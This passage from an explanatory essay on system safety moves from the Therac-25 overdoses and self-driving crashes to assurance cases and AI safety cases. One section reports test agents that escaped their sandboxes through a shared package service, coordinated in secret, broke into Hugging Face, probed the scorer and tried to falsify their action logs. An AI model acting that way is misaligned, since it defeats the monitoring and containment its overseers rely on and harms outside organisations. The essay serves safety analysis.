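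For a shallow tumour, the machine used a weak beam of electrons and spread it with magnets. For a deeper one, it fired a beam about 100 times as strong at a metal target to produce X-rays, and a filter absorbed much of the output. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient could receive a huge dose.

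An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical locks to prevent this. The maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), left some of them out of the Therac-25 and relied more on software. A single programmer wrote the software over several years, reusing parts of older programs. AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors that testing had missed. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹ and gave no reason for the figure.

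### Eight seconds in Tyler

On 21 March 1986 an operator in Tyler typed *x*, for X-rays, when she meant *e*, for electrons. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and returned to the bottom of the screen, all within eight seconds. The program handled this badly:

1. After her first entry, it began setting the machine's magnets for X-rays, which took about eight seconds.
2. It was supposed to watch for corrections during that time. But it watched only while a certain marker was on, and it switched the marker off after the first magnet.
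3. It therefore missed her correction and kept the beam settings for X-rays.
4. Another part of the program, running at the same time, did pick up the correction and moved the turntable to the position for electrons.

The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's manuals didn't explain. The dose display showed 6 units out of 202, because the beam was so intense that the sensors gave a low reading. Therac-25s often stopped for harmless reasons, as many as 40 times a day at one clinic, so the operator pressed P, for "proceed", as she usually did. The intercom was broken and the video monitor was unplugged, so she couldn't tell that the first burst had burned the patient, or that he was getting up to find help when she fired the second. He died five months later, and simulations done after the accident suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of the 180 his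 doctors had prescribed.

AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce the error. Three weeks after the first accident, a second patient in Tyler received a fatal overdose. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until he could produce Malfunction 54 at will, and found that it depended on typing fast. The operator had become faster with experience, so the machine's earlier good record came partly from a different operational profile, with slower typing.

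### Repairs that did not prevent the next accident

| Accident | AECL's response |
| --- | --- |
| Marietta, June 1985 | Told the hospital's physicist that the malfunction he suspected was impossible |
| Hamilton, July 1985 | Suspected a turntable switch, though it could not reproduce the failure, and changed the design |
| Yakima, December 1985 | Wrote that no malfunction or operator error could have caused the injury |
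| Tyler, March 1986 | Found no fault and suggested an electrical problem at the hospital |
| Tyler, April 1986 | Reproduced the error with Hager's help and told hospitals to disable the key that moved the cursor up |
| Yakima, January 1987 | Found a second software fault |

After the Hamilton overdose, AECL told hospitals that the new switch design had improved safety "by at least five orders of magnitude". The staff in Yakima had read this, so when a patient developed striped burns that December, they did not believe the machine could be responsible. They x-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. Leveson and Turner think the Hamilton overdose probably came from the software. If so, AECL's repair missed the cause, and its safety claim made the next accident harder to recognize.

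The 1987 accident in Yakima happened because a counter in the program overflowed. While the machine was getting ready, the program kept running a routine that added 1 to the counter. Another routine checked the turntable only if the counter was above zero. The counter could hold numbers only up to 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator pressed the "set" button at one of those moments, and the beam came on with the turntable in a position meant only for lining up the patient with a lamp. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of the intended 86.

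If operators press the button at random moments, this happens on average once in 256 presses. A tester who tried it 100 times would have about a two in three chance of never seeing it.

The fault behind the second Yakima accident was in a different part of the program from the Tyler fault, so correcting the Tyler fault could not have removed it. But AECL's quality manager said that the full set of changes planned after Tyler would have prevented the accident. Those changes included a circuit that would shut off the beam after one dangerous pulse, whatever its cause. Nine months after Tyler, AECL had still not installed the changes at Yakima.

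### Unreliable but safe, reliable but unsafe

After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, looked for the same fault in his Therac-20. He had noticed that whenever a new class of students used the machine, its fuses blew and its circuit breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week. The cause was the same software error as at Tyler, triggered by certain ways of editing the screen. Nobody in Chicago was injured because the protective circuits kept the beam from coming on, so the machine was safe even though its software was unreliable.

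A program can also be reliable but unsafe. When the Therac-25 paused because of a fault, its software let the operator resume with one key, up to five times, without re-entering the prescription. In Hamilton the operator did this four times in a row while the display showed "no dose", and the patient received an estimated 13,000 to 17,000 rads. The feature worked exactly as AECL had designed it, so it would have passed a test against the specification, which was itself unsafe.

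Leveson and Turner say that the Therac-25's coding errors made it unusual, because most accidents involving computers come from mistakes in the requirements, such as conditions that nobody thought of. They also regard safety as a property of the system that uses the software. For example, the same error was a nuisance in the Therac-20 but fatal in the Therac-25.

Engineers who can't make a program reliable enough may therefore still be able to make the system safe, if something simpler can stop the program from doing harm. This approach would not have helped SDI much, because a missile defense has no safe state to fall back on during an attack.

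### Hazards in a control loop

Leveson later developed a method for finding such hazards in advance, called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), and described it in her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). The analyst first decides which losses to prevent, then draws the system as a set of controllers, which act on processes and get feedback from them. A controller can be a person, a program or an organisation. For each action a controller can take, the analyst considers four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the Therac operator's "proceed" key, they might be these:

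| Unsafe control action | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Not taken when needed | Treatment stops halfway and the tumour gets too little radiation |
| Taken when it is dangerous | The patient has already had an overdose |
| Taken too early, too late or in the wrong order | The turntable is still moving |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The beam stays on after the full dose |

The analyst then asks why a sensible controller would do each of these things. Controllers act on their picture of the process, which Leveson calls a process model, and need feedback to keep it accurate. In Tyler, the operator believed the patient had received 6 units and needed 196 more. If that had been true, pressing P would have been right. But the dose display was wrong, the error message meant nothing to her, and she could not see or hear the patient.

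Each gap suggests a requirement. A sensor should indicate when a dose is beyond its range, for example, and nobody should be able to resume with one key after a dose fault. The American regulator, the FDA, eventually made AECL change the one-key resume.

AECL's 1983 analysis estimated how likely each component was to fail. STPA can find a hazard even when every component works, and it doesn't need a probability for programming errors, which nobody could have estimated. But it gives no figure for how safe the finished system is.

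### Two cars that misread a pedestrian

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car run by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software then changed its label for her several times between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. After each change, it predicted her path without using her earlier positions, so it didn't detect that she was crossing. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

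The program detected the coming collision 1.2 seconds before impact, but delayed braking for one second. Uber's engineers had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently, and they expected the operator to take over in a real emergency. At 40 miles an hour, a car travels about 18 metres in one second. METRO Magazine reports that Volvo's built-in emergency braking was off whenever Uber's system was driving. The operator had been looking at her phone, and the car gave her no warning until 0.2 seconds before impact.

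The unstable labels came from the learned part of the system. People had written the rules that discarded the earlier positions, left out jaywalkers and delayed the brakes, and all these rules worked as intended. A better classifier might have saved Herzberg, but so might several changes to other parts of the system.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's "inadequate safety culture" among the contributing factors. Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. It recorded its operators on video but rarely checked the recordings, so its managers lacked feedback on the operators. The operator also lacked feedback on the car.

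The Cruise accident in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 followed a similar pattern. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of one of the company's driverless taxis. The taxi hit her too and stopped, then pulled over towards the kerb and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and engineers from the consultancy Exponent found that the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision. Pulling over is reasonable after a minor collision, because a stopped car blocks the road. One of the taxi's cameras had recorded the woman's legs, but the software did not use this to detect that she was underneath.

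Quinn Emanuel also looked at how Cruise had dealt with its regulators. Cruise staff had shown officials a video of the accident without mentioning the dragging, and connection problems may have kept some officials from seeing it. Regulators are controllers too, and this left some of them misinformed about the accident. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

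OpenAI tests how well its models can find and exploit security flaws. It runs these tests in isolated virtual computers called sandboxes, with the usual safeguards switched off. In July 2026, agents in one of these tests escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

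OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report describe failures of containment, monitoring and incentives. The agents' sandboxes had no direct internet connection but shared an internal service that supplied software packages. The agents used this service to leave messages for each other and eventually to reach the internet.

OpenAI already had programs that monitored models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these tests. One team nevertheless noticed messages between agents and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the test, and those on call advised that it did not have to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out the package service. Engineers closed the routes they knew about, and testing resumed on 7 July. By the next day the agents had found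 a new way to exchange messages and another to reach the internet. As at Yakima, the repair fixed the known fault but left the system open to others.

The incentives came partly from training, which had sometimes rewarded models for getting around obstacles, a form of reward hacking. The test added to the problem because some of its tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks mentioned in the agents' messages were among those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be mentioned as a solved one.

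The two investigations differ somewhat on what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI says a primary driver was looking for solutions online. METR thinks the main aim of the attack was to learn how the scoring program worked. The agents already had a way to produce the right answers, but in their reasoning they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had got them. It didn't, so the attack could not have raised their scores. If METR is right, hiding the answers better would not have removed the main motive.

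After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked the surrounding infrastructure during this test. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and controls used in its products cut the rate to less than a hundredth of what it was without them. This resembles the comparison between the two Theracs, because the change was in what surrounded the model. If each agent had acted alone, a hundredfold cut would have left about seven attackers instead of 700. But these agents shared what they found, so even a few could have done serious damage.

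OpenAI also now expects staff to pause the activity after a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. The FDA had made a similar change to the Therac-25, after which a dose fault stopped treatment and the operator had to start again.

### What the investigators could see

Some of these inquiries were more independent than others. The NTSB has the legal power to demand evidence. Nobody officially investigated the Therac-25 accidents, and Leveson says in *Medical Devices* that this left only partial information about how AECL developed the software. Cruise chose and paid its own investigators.

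METR took no payment from OpenAI, but its team spent only six days on the premises and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes it. The team had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so it relied heavily on AI agents, which it calls "often-unreliable", to analyse them. METR's remit did not cover OpenAI's handling of the incident, so the missed warnings reported in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) are known mainly from OpenAI's own account. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to be able to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether a company's remedies would work.

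A well-documented accident can show which defences were missing, but it is harder to prove that a particular defence would have worked. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI had used this incident to improve the monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour, so it was a favourable test.

Accident reports are a poor guide to rates, partly because many accidents never reach an investigator. In 1989 the head of the US government's audit office told Congress that the FDA learned of fewer than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment failures involving medical devices in hospitals. Staff at the Yakima hospital recognised its first overdose only after the second, a year later. Even when the number of uses is known, the calculated rate can be misleading. In the Hugging Face case, METR says that OpenAI launched tens of thousands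 of agents, but dividing 700 by that number would give a misleading failure rate. The agents recruited each other, so the attack is statistically closer to one failure than to 700.

### Listing what a general-purpose model might do

Roel Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology, applied Leveson's approach to AI in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He argued that model design choices alone can't make an AI system safe, and that a hazard analysis must also cover the people affected and the institutions around the system. Shalaleh Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners for *From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm* (2023) and concluded that methods such as STPA could usefully structure practitioners' work on social and ethical risks, but would be hard to fit into a fast-moving industry.

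In 2025 Simon Mylius tried STPA on a hypothetical agent that works inside an AI company and might smuggle data out. His paper, *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, reports that the method found causes that a less structured analysis could miss. A similar incident happened at OpenAI a year later, though that doesn't show that the analysis would have prevented it.

STPA is hard to apply to an agent with a command line because the method begins with a list of the controller's actions. A Therac operator had a keyboard and a few commands, but the agent can type anything, and there are more than 10³⁹ possible commands of 20 characters.

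The number of possible actions is not a serious problem for STPA, because the analyst lists kinds of action. A steering wheel has countless positions, and the analyst just writes "turn left". But the name of an action has to indicate its effect. "Request a software package" sounds harmless, yet OpenAI's agents used such requests to communicate with each other.

Analysts can also work backwards from the loss. Stolen data has to leave through some connection, whatever command sends it. Engineers can list connections more easily than commands, but they can still overlook a connection or misjudge what it allows, as OpenAI did with the package service.

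A more promising approach is to treat the model as the process and analyse the people and programs that control it. They have far fewer actions available: they can start a run, grant access, stop a run or release a model. An analyst could have asked what would happen if nobody stopped a run when they should have, which is what happened on 27 June.

This approach depends on feedback, and a model may be able to interfere with the feedback about its own behavior. The Therac's beam overwhelmed the sensors by accident, but METR found that OpenAI's agents had researched ways to falsify the record of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained false entries, all on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its graders and monitors rely on. STPA's usual questions cover accidental problems with feedback, although a variant for computer security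 allows for deliberate interference.

The remedy for the Therac-25 probably applies to machine-learned agents too. AECL finally added a separate turntable sensor and a circuit that could cut off the beam independently of the software. For an agent, this would mean keeping some of the monitoring, and the means of stopping a run, where the agent cannot access them. That separation is easy to lose over time. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective after 30 years, Leveson noted that software often controls the hardware backups that still exist.

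## Combining proof, testing and design in an assurance case

Aircraft makers' claims about flight-control software are almost as extreme as AECL's figure of 10⁻¹¹ for the Therac-25, but the makers have to support them with evidence. Under the rules for commercial aircraft, catastrophic failures must be so rare that none is expected in the combined working life of all airliners of one type. Those airliners can make a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, so the failure rate must be around 10⁻⁹ an hour. By the 3/*t* rule, testing would take about 340,000 years to show this rate. Regulators still certify airliners, and the safety record suggests that they are mostly right to do so.

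*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024, revised June 2025) explains that testing is only a small part of the evidence in an assurance case. Most of the confidence comes from understanding how the software works.

### What the design contributes

Aircraft engineers first look for hazards and write requirements to prevent them. They must then show that the specification satisfies the requirements, that the program matches the specification, and that nothing else in the program does any harm. An assurance case presents this as a structured argument. Proofs, reviews and tests support small claims, which support larger ones, up to the claim that the system is safe enough.

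Suppose this work makes an expert 95% confident that the software has no faults. Bayesian inference can combine that belief with test results, but it normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody could justify. Conservative Bayesian inference uses only what the expert can justify, here the 95%, and assumes the worst about the rest.

Say the program has run for *n* hours without failing, and we want to know its chance of running for another 10*n*. If the remaining 5% of belief were on a very high failure rate, the test would probably have exposed it. If it were on a very low rate, the program would probably survive the next 10*n* hours anyway. The worst case is in between, at about one failure every 4*n* hours. A program like that has a 78% chance of passing the test and then only an 8% chance of lasting another 10*n* hours. The overall chance of success is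 therefore at least

(0.95 + 0.05 × 0.78 × 0.08) / (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.78) ≈ 96.4%.

Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that, with 95% prior confidence, *n* failure-free hours support a claim about 10*n* more. A tester with no prior knowledge could expect only about a 9% chance of 10*n* more hours without failure, by the rule that gave even odds for another *n* hours.

The test contributes little to the 96.4%, because someone who is 95% sure that a program has no faults is already at least 95% sure that it will survive the next 10*n* hours, or any other period. So the result depends almost entirely on whether the expert's 95% confidence was justified. Aviation's record suggests that its experts' confidence usually is, but it has to cover the requirements as well as the code. Bloomfield and Rushby list the Boeing 737 MAX crashes among accidents in which unexpected interactions between parts of a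 system played a role.

### Staged deployment

Even with the factor of ten, supporting a billion hours of flight would take 100 million hours of testing. But a new airliner fleet accumulates those hours gradually. If the first few aircraft fly 100,000 hours in their first year, 10,000 hours of testing is enough to begin with, and ten copies of the software running in parallel could complete that in about six weeks. A year without failures then supports a longer period with more aircraft, and so on. Bloomfield and Rushby call this bootstrapping.

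Philip Koopman, who works on the safety of self-driving cars, objects to bootstrapping when it relies only on tests and experience. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, he accepts it when there is good reason for confidence beforehand. Without that confidence, a period with no failures gives only even odds that the next period of the same length will also have none.

Koopman also points out that the first users run a greater risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby agree but think this is ethical, because the estimated risk is tolerable from the start and then falls. That answer is reasonable for passengers who know they are boarding a new type of aircraft, but less convincing for pedestrians near a new type of car, who didn't agree to the risk.

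### Where learned systems break the chain

Nobody can become 95% confident in a learned system by reading its parameters. Many of these systems also plainly have faults. The digit reader, for example, gets 8% of its images wrong. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) therefore start from a weaker belief than "no faults", that a system has probably met a demanding target short of perfection.

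In their example, a company designs driverless cars to be 100 times safer than human drivers, who cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. It wants to be 95% sure that the cars are at least as safe as people. The conservative assumption is that cars which meet the target only just meet it, and cars which miss it are only just worse than human drivers, because a road test would have the most trouble exposing those. After *n* miles without a death, the odds that the cars met the target have grown by a factor of

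*e*^((*p* − ε)*n*),

where *p* is the human death rate per mile and ε is a hundredth of it. Being 95% sure means having odds of 19 to 1. A company that was 90% confident before the road test starts at 9 to 1, so its odds only have to roughly double.

| Confidence before road testing | Growth needed in the odds | Miles without a death |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 2.1 times | 69 million |
| 50% | 19 times | 273 million |
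| 10% | 171 times | 476 million |

Zhao and colleagues give the first and last distances. The middle distance follows from the same formula and is almost equal to the 275 million miles required by Kalra and Paddock's method.

After 69 million clean miles, the company that started with 90% confidence is 95% sure that its cars are as safe as human drivers. A company that started with 10% confidence would be only 19% sure after the same record. The road test can't show which company started with the right confidence. The method also never supports a claim stricter than the original target, however far the cars drive.

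The 90% is an illustration, not a measurement of any real car. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this kind of confidence could come from simple safety systems that don't use learning, such as one that stops the car. These systems might also keep the car's overall safety steady while its maker updates the learned parts. But an updated driving program can get into new kinds of trouble that the backup may not handle well, even if it handled the earlier kinds well.

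### Guarding the learned part

Bloomfield and Rushby want designers to trust the learned part as little as possible. A guard, a simpler component built by conventional methods, checks what the learned part does and overrides it when necessary. For example, a learned program might fly a drone that is safe as long as it stays in a certain block of airspace. An ordinary navigation system can detect when the drone is about to leave, and an ordinary guidance system can turn it back. Engineers then need strong evidence only about the guard and the equipment it relies on.

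Suppose the learned program would leave the airspace once in 1,000 flights, and there is a 5% chance that the guard has a fault. The chance of a breach on any flight is then at most 0.001 × 0.05, or one in 20,000. This figure is an average over two possibilities, because the guard probably has no fault and never fails, but if it does have one, it might fail whenever the drone needs it. Multiplying is valid here because a guard without faults stops the drone even on inputs that are hard for the learned program. Two learned programs tend to fail on the same hard inputs, so their failure rates usually can't be multiplied.

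Designers can sometimes make a guard possible by changing the task, for example by running a driverless shuttle on its own fenced track so that it doesn't have to recognise pedestrians. On an ordinary street, both a driverless car and any guard for it have to recognise pedestrians, and the most reliable methods of doing so use machine learning, which the guard was supposed to avoid.

A simple emergency brake avoids some of the difficulty, but it can't prevent every accident. Bloomfield and Rushby cite American tests in which automatic brakes helped somewhat in rear-end collisions but did not help in sideways collisions at intersections. A brake that reacts to everything would also be dangerous, as Uber's engineers knew when they added their one-second delay. Some hazards don't involve a collision. San Francisco, for example, has reported dozens of cases in which robotaxis got in the way of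 emergency crews.

A guard with learned perception could notice more, but it would need evidence of its own. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest making such a guard as different as possible from the main system and guarding it with something simpler. They admit that no feasible test could show that the main system and the guard fail independently, for the reason found in the multiversion experiments.

Safeguards around AI agents divide in the same way. A sandbox is like the boundary of the drone's airspace, because it can block a connection without interpreting the agent's intent. Inspecting the network could in principle have revealed the route the agents took to Hugging Face. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning is more like a guard with learned perception, because it has to interpret the text, which usually only another language model can do.

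### Confidence in the model itself

The other approach looks for reasons to trust the learned system itself, through careful training, evaluation and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). The best argument for it is that guards stop being enough as a system becomes more useful. An assistant that can send email can do harm with an email, and no boundary separates harmful messages from harmless ones.

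OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a shift of this kind. During training, the company relies heavily on sandboxes and monitoring. As a model gets wider access, alignment (whether it acts as people intend) and controls in the surrounding system become more important. But OpenAI says it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. After release, it therefore depends more on evidence it considers incomplete, though it still monitors models in most settings.

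Interpretability could in principle replace the engineer's understanding of the code, but Bloomfield and Rushby think progress so far falls well short of what assurance needs. Finding one dangerous mechanism is useful, but supporting a claim like the 95% one would require good grounds for thinking there are no others.

Evaluations can miss failures too. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that the company had given some of its staff access to a model trained for long tasks and found kinds of failure that its tests before deployment had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited use. It saw this as support for deploying models in stages, and the stages did expose the problem while there were few users. But because the tests had missed the problem,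 they were a weak basis for prior confidence, and Koopman's objection applies to staged deployment without a basis for that confidence.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

A safety case is an assurance case whose main claim is about safety. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the idea in 1965. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) adapted it to advanced AI in *Safety Cases* and proposed four kinds of argument: the system cannot cause a catastrophe, strong controls would prevent one, the system could cause one but is trustworthy, or credible AI advisers judge it safe. The same year, Anthropic sketched hypothetical safety cases for a model whose developers could no longer rule out dangerous abilities. The UK's AI Security Institute later wrote templates, including one for arguing that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks.

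Arguments from inability require the least understanding of a model, since a system that can't do something won't do it, whatever its parameters contain. But these arguments stop holding as models become more capable. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI needed other arguments for models that were still in training.

OpenAI published guidelines titled *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026. They call for structured safety documents before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for what it does. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and says they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

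The technical part covers alignment, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should check training tasks for flaws that reward cheating, track whether models recognise tests, keep records that agents can't alter, and attack their own sandboxes to find gaps. There are also rules for staff. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* reports that someone else on the team must write a dissent that looks for holes in the safety case, and the trainers have to answer it. Each senior reviewer can veto the run. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

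By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. At the end of that month, it proposed that all leading developers should have to show sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, starting with evidence that they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour (News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026).

The most detailed independent criticism came before the guidelines. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) complained that AI developers used the term "safety case" but left out most of the method. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions that engineers made throughout its development, and firing birds into it is only one of the checks. AI developers mostly argued that a finished model was safe because tests had found nothing wrong. One template cited evidence for the claim that a system posed no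 risk of a novel cyberattack, but gave no argument for why the evidence was enough. Feakins and colleagues warned that such documents could become "paper safety", produced to approve a decision that somebody had already made.

OpenAI's guidelines address part of this, because they apply during training and require someone to argue against the case. But they cover only reinforcement learning, which begins after a model has learned from a huge amount of text, and they leave out deployment. Feakins and colleagues had objected to splitting a safety case by stages, because decisions made in one stage affect the risks in the next. The November account covers several stages, with a safety review between them.

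The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the guidelines but doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system (thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*). He also wanted a misaligned attempt to count as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. Similarly, airlines report minor failures and investigators look into them, because a harmless failure may be an early sign of a catastrophic one. A developer that counted only successful escapes would lose most of its evidence about how close its models had come to escaping.

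### When the evidence conflicts

The different kinds of evidence are most consistent for simple barriers, such as a network boundary. An engineer can inspect the boundary, prove properties of its parts, attack it and record how it performs, using each method to check the others. A clean test record can't establish a very low failure rate without some other reason for confidence.

Test results and experience in use conflict more often about the model itself. When OpenAI's tests found no problem and its staff then found one, the staff's experience was the better guide, because the tests were only meant to predict what would happen in use. The conflict is harder to interpret when a model does badly on tests but has caused no known trouble in use. The tests may be too harsh, or users may not have noticed the failures.

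Improving one kind of evidence can also damage another. Suppose a developer finds plans to cheat in a model's written reasoning and trains the model to stop writing them. The model may learn not to cheat, or it may learn to cheat without mentioning it. Either way, a monitor that checks the reasoning raises fewer alarms, and the safety case looks stronger. Under OpenAI's guidelines, the programs that score a model during training should not have access to its reasoning, so that the reasoning remains useful as evidence.
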